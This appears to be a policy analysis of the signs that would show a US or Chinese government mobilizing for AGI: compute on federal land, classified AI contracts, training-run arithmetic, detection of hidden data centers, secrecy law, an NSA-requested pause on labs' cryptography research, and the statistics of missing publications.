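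The mission's computing platform could serve other goals. The order calls for computing resources "capable of supporting large-scale model training", as quoted by Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes a platform that combines cloud services with the laboratories' supercomputers and covers both open and classified systems. More than 15 agencies, including the Pentagon, had joined the mission by July 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*.

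At a summit that month, the president's science adviser announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) also lists 278 funded projects and a consortium of more than 340 members. Microsoft promised $60 million, two thirds of it in cloud and AI credits for researchers. By October the first-year total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The awards are for science, and the phrase "Super Intelligence" in the title comes from the September renaming order.

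Even if the government spent the whole $5 billion in one year, it would be about 4% of the lower annual cost that Berg and Ho give for an AI Manhattan Project. Dividing the money among hundreds of projects also suggests that the government isn't aiming for a single large model. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, told Zhang that reports of his office diverting other research funds to Genesis were wrong. If the reports were right, taking money from other scientists would show real commitment, but the commitment would still be to AI for science.

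The Energy Department's supercomputers are large by scientific standards but modest by industry standards. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) puts them at more than 4 × 10^21 operations per second on about 230 megawatts. Power is easier to compare across sites, because the operations figure counts low-precision arithmetic, which chips do much faster. A single Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has 237 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Epoch AI estimates that the site's peak performance equals that of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

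One planned machine, Solstice, would be big enough to matter. The Energy Department announced it in October 2025 for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. That is roughly equivalent to 250,000 H100s, which could repeat GPT-4's training in under three days. The department publishes which research projects get time on its open supercomputers. If scientists lost their time on a machine like Solstice for several months without explanation, that would be a much better sign of mobilization than another round of Genesis awards.

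### Data centers on federal land

In April 2025 the Energy Department identified 16 federal sites that could host AI data centers. That July, Trump signed an order to speed up permits, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025). The Energy Department then chose four sites to offer to developers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. The largest project so far is at a fifth site, Portsmouth in Ohio, where the government once enriched uranium.

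| Site | Developer | Planned capacity | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, owned by SoftBank of Japan | 10 GW | Grading under way; first 800 MW due to start operating in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, an investment firm | 1.8 GW | Completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum, an engineering contractor | 1 GW | Chosen in July to negotiate a lease |
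| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | Department turned proposals down for now |

Companies are paying for these projects, and the government is acting as their landlord. The Paducah campus involves more than $100 billion of private money, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). At Savannah River, NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, stresses that it has not made a final award. Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reports that the department wants to finish the Ohio and Kentucky leases first. Officials nonetheless present the projects as part of a race with China, and ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes AI superiority as a top administration priority.

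The main tenant of the planned Portsmouth data center campus is OpenAI, though official descriptions could easily lead an observer to mistake the project for the start of a national AGI program. The campus is on former nuclear weapons land and has help from Washington. *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026), a notice from the Permitting Council, which coordinates federal permits for big projects, calls it a "frontier training AI data center". *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reports that OpenAI will lease about 8 gigawatts for 20 years, while SB Energy owns and operates the buildings. Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and support its credit.

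The permit filings are more informative than the announcements. In March, officials said the campus would stand on the old plant site, but SB Energy's permit applications described data centers on more than 1,000 acres of private land nearby. *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026) reports that the company has since cut that area to less than 500 acres, partly because of a sensitive cultural site. The change delayed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. If the government lets a cultural site delay the country's largest AI campus, it is probably not running a crash program there. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, made families leave their land at short notice.

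Two other details also suggest that the state is acting as a landlord. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that the Ohio project will temporarily use less electricity, or supply backup power, when the local grid is in trouble. Neither the Ohio nor the Kentucky announcement mentions reserving a share of the chips for the government. The state would move from landlord toward partner or director if a lease reserved such a share for training, or if a government agency replaced OpenAI as the tenant.

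### Classified networks and the difference between running and training

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that eight companies would deploy AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks are at Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

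The Pentagon disclosed no payments or start dates in the announcement, and some companies were still settling their contracts. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not confirm whether all eight already had full authorization. Two months later, the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complained that the department had released no meaningful information about the contracts' limits on misuse.

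The agreements the Pentagon disclosed look like procurement. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (the administration's new name for the Pentagon is the War Department) concerns "lawful operational use" and does not mention training models. After its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon also wanted several suppliers so that it would not depend on one. A government consolidating the country's AI effort would be more likely to work with fewer labs.

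Agencies can use a commercial model on secret files without training it on them. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, describes the usual method. An analyst types a question, and software searches a walled-off library of documents that the analyst is allowed to see. It passes the relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer from them. The system can then delete the exchange. Training a model on the files would be riskier, because the model might reveal one analyst's secrets to another. German mentions a report that the Pentagon was discussing such training. Adjusting a finished model takes far less compute than building a new one, so this training would also be weak evidence of mobilization.

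Ordinary use requires little compute, as a rough calculation shows. The Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, had 1.3 million users in its first five months, who entered tens of millions of prompts. If there were 50 million prompts, each involving 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), and the model used 200 billion parameters for each token, the total would be 10^23 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. An H100 working at a tenth of its peak speed does 10^14 operations per second, so about 80 of them could have carried the average load. AI agents need much more compute, since they may work for hours on one request. But even a thousand times as much use would take 80,000 H100s, less than half of what Google has in Omaha.

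The Pentagon would therefore struggle to justify several hundred thousand chips at one site by pointing to chatbots. Running fleets of agents could become a more believable explanation over time. Observers also can't tell what a site is for from its chips alone, because the same chip can run models and train them. In much of modern training, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, which uses the hardware in almost the same way as serving customers. Observers would need to know whether the site had outside users and whether it produced new models.

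### What an AI Manhattan Project could buy

Berg and Ho use two methods to estimate the largest training run a national project could complete by the end of 2027, which they put at 2 × 10^29 operations. The first method starts from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% spent on hardware. They assume that an H100 performs 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar it costs, that newer chips improve on this by 30% a year, and that 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed. Chips reach about 40% of their peak speed in training. A 100-day run would then total 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

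The second route starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware in the United States in mid-2025 at about $99 billion and projected further spending of about $230 billion a year. Together, these would amount to 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. This route requires one project to get most of the country's AI chips, so millions of people and businesses would notice their AI services getting worse.

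The estimate leaves out several obstacles. Labs normally do smaller test runs before a very large one, and more money can't easily speed these up. A sudden government order would raise chip prices. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, but it would also cut off the project's supply of chips.

Berg and Ho's power estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. It assumes 40% utilization, but a chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed can still draw close to full power. In later data, Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. At that efficiency, 27 million H100-equivalents would need almost 12 gigawatts before cooling. Berg and Ho expected to meet the demand mainly with 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants already planned for 2027, which would not be enough.

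No private site has come close to the size of the project in Berg and Ho's estimate. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI projected that xAI's Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with a capacity of about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly a twentieth of Berg and Ho's total. TechSpot reported an Epoch AI estimate that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio drew about 691 megawatts and had cost $18 billion. OpenAI's lease at Portsmouth is larger than 7.4 gigawatts, but the last phases are due in 2032. A project of the estimated size would have to link many existing sites to finish its training run by the end of 2027.

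### From a site's power to a training run

An observer can often learn how much power a site uses before learning anything about its chips. Power is enough for a rough estimate of what the site could train. The first 800-megawatt phase at Portsmouth serves as an example, assuming that OpenAI filled it with chips of the kind on sale in 2026:

1. **Power per chip.** Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Route 23, Ohio*, an investment newsletter, estimates that 4,096 AMD chips at another Ohio site will use about 10 megawatts at the meter. That is about 2.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers, networking and cooling.
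2. **Number of chips.** 800 megawatts ÷ 2.4 kilowatts is about 330,000 chips.
3. **Peak speed.** A chip of this generation performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, 2.5 times as many as an H100. The site would have about 825,000 H100-equivalents and a peak of 8.3 × 10^20 operations per second.
4. **Useful speed.** At 40% of the peak, it would complete 3.3 × 10^20 operations per second, or about 2.9 × 10^25 per day.

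Dividing the size of a training run by the last figure gives its length:

| Training run | Operations | Time at the 800 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 18 hours |
| Grok 3, the largest known run in mid-2025 | 4 × 10^26 | 2 weeks |
| Ten times Grok 3 | 4 × 10^27 | 20 weeks |
| Berg and Ho's national project | 2 × 10^29 | 19 years |

Labs rarely disclose the size of their newest runs, so the third row is only a stand-in for a frontier run today. A government would need about 1.1 gigawatts to finish that run in 100 days. Amazon's planned expansion for government customers would be enough if it were all in one place. The Energy Department's 230 megawatts would take about 16 months, even if all its supercomputers had the latest chips and did nothing else. The full 10-gigawatt campus at Portsmouth could complete Berg and Ho's run in about a year and a half.

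These training times could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's Omaha site has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt now and will have about 2,300 in 2028, as newer chips arrive. Someone who knows a site's power but not its chips' generation can't tell which figure applies. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could also halve the time.

### State-built compute in China

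China's government has been planning data centers on a national scale for years. Its "East Data, West Computing" program, launched in February 2022, set up eight hubs and ten clusters of data centers, many of them in western provinces with cheap power and land. State-owned telecom companies run a large part of the network. Local governments added many "intelligent computing centers" of their own in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT made AI popular.

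A new state-backed data center is weak evidence of mobilization in China, where such centers are already common. Many of the local centers have also proved hard to use. Reports in 2025 put typical utilization at 20% to 30%, and the authorities began planning a network to sell the spare capacity. Small centers in different provinces, with different makes of chip, are hard to combine for one training run.

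In 2025 Beijing told state-funded data centers in the early stages of construction to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. The order was costly for the projects, which shows a real commitment to independence from foreign suppliers. A government trying to reach AGI as fast as possible would more likely use every good chip it could get, so the order is weak evidence against a short crash program. It would fit a longer program that had to survive sanctions.

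Outsiders can study some of the Chinese sites. Epoch AI's research list, *AI data centers*, includes a November 2026 report on Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia and what it reveals about China's "compute gap". Horinger is one of the ten national clusters, so growth there is expected under the published plan. It would be more surprising if the state moved chips from many local centers to one cluster and gave them all to a single lab, or if a commercial cluster stopped accepting paying customers.

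### How a hidden data center might be found

The sites covered so far are ones their owners announce. A state could also build one in secret, and most research on detecting such sites comes from work on how countries might verify a treaty limiting AI.

Satellite images are the usual starting point for finding new computing capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their use to detect construction of data centers, chip factories and power plants as highly feasible within a year. But the images are unlikely to show whether a data center is for AI, and they may not distinguish it from another industrial building unless its cooling equipment identifies it. The paper also rates infrared imaging as highly feasible, because a busy data center may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night.

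Epoch AI finds sites for its public map of data centers through news, company announcements, satellite images and other open sources, according to its *Methodology*. It estimates their power and compute from site images, permits and company disclosures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats images as an independent check on permits and company disclosures. In November 2025, the map covered only an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide, even though nobody was trying very hard to hide the sites. Some of the rest was in sites below 100 megawatts, which attract less attention.

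Observers have time to notice a large data center before it opens. Large sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Building them also takes thousands of workers. Brookfield's Paducah campus should create about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones, so job advertisements, worker housing and traffic would be far more noticeable before the site opened than afterward.

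Electricity use can be an unreliable clue. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, with 70% confidence, which is probably an undercount. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and at that size their power use looks like that of hospitals, hotels or cold-storage warehouses. A foreign utility may refuse to share its data. A state can also generate its own power off the grid, which would not look odd because private data centers are starting to do this routinely.

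A search for secret data centers can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one secret site exists among 1,000 data centers of similar size, and that a method catches 90% of secret sites but wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones. It would flag about 20 innocent sites, so any flagged site would have only about a 4% chance of being the secret one. With 30,000 sites, the method would produce about 600 false alarms. Investigators would therefore have to combine several methods. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends comparing power use with satellite images, since a data center that looks like a warehouse may use far more electricity than a warehouse would. Close-range sensors that detect physical traces of activity are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

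A government could narrow the search by comparing the number of AI chips a country has received with the number in its known data centers, then looking for the rest. But sales records are poor once chips pass through resellers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. That range would fill anything from a minor site to a frontier-scale one.

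*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, though only in demanding conditions. At 40% of peak speed, such a site could repeat Grok 3's training in about four months. It would be easiest to detect during installation, because only a few factories make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked. Finding it afterward would be much harder, although maintenance might reveal it. A data center in a disused mine would be easier to maintain and to disguise during construction, but it might be easier to detect once it was running.

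### A program that builds nothing

A government may not need to hide a data center, because a state program could move into a private site already built for frontier training, as some in the United States are. The buildings, power lines and heat would stay the same. Researchers who map data centers already often cannot tell who is using them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that deals between labs and their cloud providers are sometimes secret.

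For the United States, this is the most serious weakness of physical signs. It applies less to a country whose best private sites are too small for the training run it wants, because that country would still have to build or move something. It also applies less to a program that wants more than one lab's compute. If the government took over a cluster that had been serving the public, customers would lose capacity, and rental prices for large groups of connected chips might jump. Prices alone would be poor evidence, because commercial demand also affects them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Elon Musk wrote in late November 2026 that rents were rising for large blocks of compute and falling for small ones. Ordinary competition between labs could explain that.

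A government could avoid most of these traces by working with one lab on sites that had never served outside customers. But it would then give up the main advantage of a national project, pooling the country's compute. To pool it, the state would have to take compute from rival labs, whose staff, investors and customers would all have reasons to complain.

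## Classified research and limits on publication

A government could run a program inside a private lab without changing the buildings or power lines, but the lab's researchers could no longer publish everything they found. Missing papers helped expose the atomic bomb project, but they don't always indicate a state program. The physicists who withheld fission papers in 1940 did so on their own initiative. To judge a gap in AI publication, an observer first needs to know what the state has the power to make secret.

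### What US law can make secret

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the rules for classifying information on most subjects. An official can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, commissioned it or controls it. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. Basic research with no clear connection to national security cannot be classified.

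A lab that trains a model with its own money on its own chips normally falls outside classification rules. Officials cannot classify its methods just because they are sensitive, even if they are more sensitive than most government secrets. But when an agency pays a company for classified work, the contract includes a specification of what is secret and at what level, and the company has to protect whatever it produces under that contract. A government could therefore make AGI research secret by giving a lab a classified contract for research it was already doing. The payment could be tiny compared with the lab's own spending, and the specification would probably stay private.

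A partly secret contract with an AI lab can be ordinary purchasing. If the Pentagon pays a lab to run a finished model on classified files, the files and the model's answers are secret, but the lab can still publish how it trained the model. A contract that classified the training method would be much harder to explain that way, so it would be a stronger sign of mobilization.

The main exception to the ownership rule is information about nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on designing these weapons or making the nuclear material for them is secret from the moment anyone creates it, which lawyers call "born secret". In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case six months later, after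 a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

If an AI model worked out a nuclear weapon design, a private company would be holding data that is "born secret" under the Atomic Energy Act. The Act would restrict the design but not the method used to train the model. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI methods secret from birth, and would have to define publicly what the law covered. Such a law would be a strong sign that the government wanted control of AGI, because buying AI services or testing models before release does not require so broad a rule. However, a government trying to stop AGI might also want such a law to keep dangerous methods from spreading.

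The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to patent applications from private work. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies, and if an agency objects to publication, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, and the agencies can have it renewed indefinitely. An inventor who violates it can lose the patent and face up to two years in prison.

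About 6,000 patent secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to Patent Office counts that the Federation of American Scientists publishes. The office receives about 600,000 applications a year and typically issues around a hundred new orders, or one for every several thousand applications. Only a minority of the new orders go to private inventors working without government money.

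A secrecy order on an AI invention would be nearly impossible for outsiders to detect. The Patent Office normally publishes applications after 18 months, but applicants who file only in the United States can ask it not to, so a missing application is weak evidence of an order. The annual counts of secrecy orders aren't broken down by technology, and ten orders on training methods would fall within the normal year-to-year variation. Labs also tend to keep their training methods secret instead of filing for patents, so there would often be no application for an order to cover.

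Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods, even when a company shares that knowledge with its own foreign staff at home. But the rules exempt published information and most research intended for publication, so they put more pressure on companies that keep secrets than on academics. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except openly published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

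If the government applied such controls to AI research, labs would have to separate their staff by nationality. Foreign researchers would lose access to some code and projects, and many would talk about it. The controls that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 also affected foreign staff, but they applied to finished models.

### A secret test and a secret framework

The government also made part of its supervision of private models secret. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before even a limited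 release to "other trusted partners", whom the two choose together.

Officials could have kept the test secret and still published the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export-control rules have done this for decades. They gave companies a published figure, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A similar rule for AI would let a developer predict, before a training run ends, whether the government would want to review the model.

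The White House chose to keep its whole AI framework private, and only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy had asked for the framework's text, the names of its participants and its legal authority, and sued on September 1, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

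The lawsuit still produced useful information, because a government that withholds records in such a case usually has to give the court and the other side an index of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the October 30 index, which lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government withheld it partly as classified information. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, confirmed that courts generally accept that ground if officials have followed the classification rules.

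Another 28 records are messages sent to AI labs between June 25 and September 17, naming partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first was sent five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were already controlling access while they wrote the rules. The government also told Protect Democracy that the partners came from the labs' confidential customer lists. This counts against mobilization, because a government would need those lists to supervise a commercial release but would have little use for them if it wanted to reserve the model for its own research.

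The government can also refuse to say whether any records exist, as it often does for intelligence programs. If it answered a later request about frontier models that way, after providing an index for this one, it would probably be because the subject had become more sensitive.

Government testers also seem to have stopped publishing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, had published some of its findings. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites reports that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing them. De Mooy places that instruction within days of the June order. The timing suggests that officials were moving model testing from a civilian office that published its findings to agencies that don't. This would be consistent with mobilization, but officials would do the same if they only wanted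 to avoid telling hackers which models were most useful.

### The encryption pause

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely slow to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, for example, but recovering them from the product is not. A mathematical shortcut for reversing these calculations would expose private messages, payments and many government secrets.

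*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The labs had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

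*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, adds dates for the pauses. The chronology lists events in the order they happened, with the date each became public.

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Labs report their progress to the government | From summer 2026 | In outline on December 2 |
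| Anthropic puts cryptography research on hold | October | December 3; the month on December 7 |
| OpenAI pauses similar work | By late November | November 30 |
| Google's cryptography research nearly stops | November | December 7 |
| NSA urges a faster move to new encryption | December 2 | December 2 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses | December 5 | December 5 |

Three federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) and said that the companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Their statement doesn't mention a request to pause, which several news organizations have reported, citing anonymous sources. VandeHei also reports that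 the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, without naming them or saying how many. No other outlet has confirmed this.

Here the NSA secretly told three leading labs what to do with their most advanced mathematics in order to slow their research, at least on this subject. An observer who had learned of the contact in October, but not its purpose, might reasonably have suspected an AGI project. Secret contact between the NSA and the labs is a weaker sign of mobilization than it would have been a few years ago. A government that is only supervising the labs is now also likely to be in secret contact with them, so the likelihood ratio is probably not far above 1.

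The next stage could look more like state direction. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA wanted any further cryptography research confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Reuters describes proposals under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

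The legal basis is also unclear. The discoveries came from the companies' own research, so ordinary classification would not cover them without a contract or other government control. The government can classify its own analysis of what the labs reported, but that doesn't make the original mathematics government property. Even so, one of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified. The labs have strong reasons to cooperate even if the government's legal authority is weak. They depend on the government for export licenses and contracts, and few executives would want to be blamed for a broken banking system.

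Supporters and critics of the pause disagree mostly about whether other countries will make the same discoveries anyway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources complained that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

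If officials accepted that argument, they might replace the pause with a secret race. A small cleared team that reports to the NSA could serve either policy, so creating one would not by itself show which the government had chosen. If the government gave the team chips and a list of codes to break, it would be directing the work, but the goal would still be codebreaking, which the NSA has always done. If the restrictions spread from cryptography to general methods of training AI and the research continued in secret, that would look like mobilization for AGI.

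Outsiders could work out part of the secret from its side effects. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects several attempts. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, looked at which algorithms the NSA told people to replace and inferred that the labs might have found a way to break 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type of encryption, with ordinary computers. Academic cryptographers normally argue in public about any claimed weakness within hours, so when they said very little about the biggest news in their field, Soghoian understood that those who knew the details had promised secrecy.

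Counting papers would have been a less reliable way to detect the secrecy. On November 30, when Anthropic had reportedly been holding back its cryptography research for at least a month, it published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind much of the newer encryption. The papers were unrelated to the secret weaknesses and may have been finished earlier, but a count would have shown that Anthropic was still publishing on cryptography.

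### The voluntary review of the 1980s

The NSA had tried to restrain cryptographers before. In the mid-1970s, university researchers began publishing strong new encryption methods in a field the agency had previously had almost to itself. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that its conferences might be violating export law. The following year the government imposed patent secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a cheap voice scrambler by a group of private inventors. It lifted both orders within months after protests.

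The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought together a group of academics and an NSA lawyer. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

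Many cryptographers cooperated with the NSA's review, and the agency seems to have objected to few of their papers. The field grew quickly meanwhile, so someone counting publications would not have noticed the review. The government failed to keep strong encryption rare. It tried again in the 1990s by restricting exports of encryption software, but had largely given up by 2000.

The pause of 2026 goes further than the 1980s review. Reviewers then saw papers after the research was done, whereas in 2026 the labs stopped work before there was anything to review. The 1980s arrangement was public, so cryptographers could argue about it and outsiders could take it into account when interpreting gaps in the literature. It also depended on the cooperation of academics at many universities, while in 2026 the NSA needed agreement from only three companies, because few others had models that could do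 the work. AGI research is similarly concentrated, which makes a quiet request more practical than it was in 1981.

### How to look for missing papers

Research groups publish irregularly, so some will fall silent for months by chance. If papers appear independently at a steady average rate, the chance that a group publishes nothing over a period is:

P(no papers) = e^(−rate × time)

A group that averages one paper a month has about a 2% chance (e^(−4)) of publishing none in a given four-month period. Among 100 such groups, about two will publish nothing in that period by chance.

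| Group's average output | None in 4 months | None in 6 months | None in 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper every two months | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| One paper a month | 2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Two papers a month | 0.03% | Less than 0.001% | Less than 0.001% |

The longer an analyst watches a research group, the more likely it is that a long gap between papers will occur by chance. A group that averages one paper a month has about a 16% chance of at least one gap of four months or longer in a year. An analyst who follows 100 such groups and investigates every gap of that length would open about 16 investigations a year even if no secret program existed.

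The number of groups that stop publishing at the same time is more informative. Suppose a secret program recruits five of the 100 groups, and each of the five then has a 60% chance of publishing nothing for four months. The other 95 publish as usual.

| What the analyst sees in four months | Chance with the program | Chance without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one silent group | Almost 100% | 84% | 1.2 |
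| At least five silent groups | 54% | 4% | About 14 |

A story about one vanished research team is therefore worth almost nothing by itself, while a count across the whole field can be worth a good deal. The ratio of 14 depends on the invented figures, and real papers are less regular than the formula assumes. AI researchers rush to finish papers before a few big conference deadlines each year, so long gaps are more common than the table suggests, and many groups have them at the same time. A practical search would go through these steps:

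1. **Fix the list first.** Choose the groups and subjects before looking at recent output. An analyst who starts from a suspicious gap will always find one.
2. **Count people as well as groups.** A group may continue to publish after its three best researchers have stopped.
3. **Compare the same months of earlier years.** This removes most of the effect of conference deadlines.
4. **Compare neighboring subjects.** If a group stops publishing on training methods but continues with medical imaging, illness or lost funding is a poor explanation.
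5. **Find out where the people are.** Look for new employers, conference talks, shared code, teaching and students. Most researchers who vanish from the literature have taken another job, started a company or moved into management.
6. **Look for a common cause.** Several groups may go silent together because one company has hired them all or a grant program has ended.

Publication delays also shorten the lead time. Papers often appear months after the research, so a group that joined a secret program in January might still be publishing old results in June. An analyst who waits for four months without a paper would not notice until October. A rushed program could be running at scale by then.

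### Commercial secrecy

Frontier labs had cut back on publication well before the government asked for any limits. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in an open paper. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and amount of compute, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying papers it considered strategic by six months and had made it harder to publish anything that might help competitors.

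A lab's silence about how it trains its models is almost no evidence of mobilization, because the lab would keep a major improvement in training secret to protect its profits whether or not the state was involved. Flerov's inference from missing papers worked because American physicists in 1940 had almost no commercial reason to hide fission research.

Silence is a more useful indicator when it goes against a lab's commercial interests. Labs advertise high test scores, new customers and famous recruits. If a lab stopped announcing models and withdrew existing ones while it kept hiring and adding chips, the state might be paying for the work. The lab might also be worried about safety, or might be using its best models to build better ones before selling anything.

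The missing-papers test works better on university groups and the government's open laboratories than on the AI labs, because university and government researchers need publications to win jobs and grants. But much of the work closest to AGI takes more compute than universities have. The test works best in fields that matter to AGI and where researchers still publish, such as chip design, training across many distant data centers, and the mathematics of making training more efficient.

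### Limits on publication in China

No general Chinese ban on publishing AI research is publicly known, but the government has more legal power to impose one than the US government does. China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology, and officials can declare a company's work secret without having a contract with the company. Many Chinese universities and institutes also require authors to pass a confidentiality check before submitting a paper. These checks are routine, so their use on AI research is weak evidence of mobilization.

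China has limited foreign access to its research. In 2023 its largest academic database, CNKI, cut off many foreign subscribers from collections that included dissertations and conference papers. An analyst abroad could mistake the loss of access for a fall in Chinese research, so counts of Chinese publications have to allow for changes in access.

Supercomputing is a closer precedent for secrecy about computing capacity. China used to submit its fastest machines to an international ranking, but it did not publicize two that it completed around 2021, when American sanctions on its supercomputing centers were growing. Foreign experts still learned a good deal about one of them because Chinese scientists described the calculations they had run on it in papers submitted for an international prize. Researchers who want recognition can reveal some of what a state keeps secret, at least while the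 state allows them to publish.

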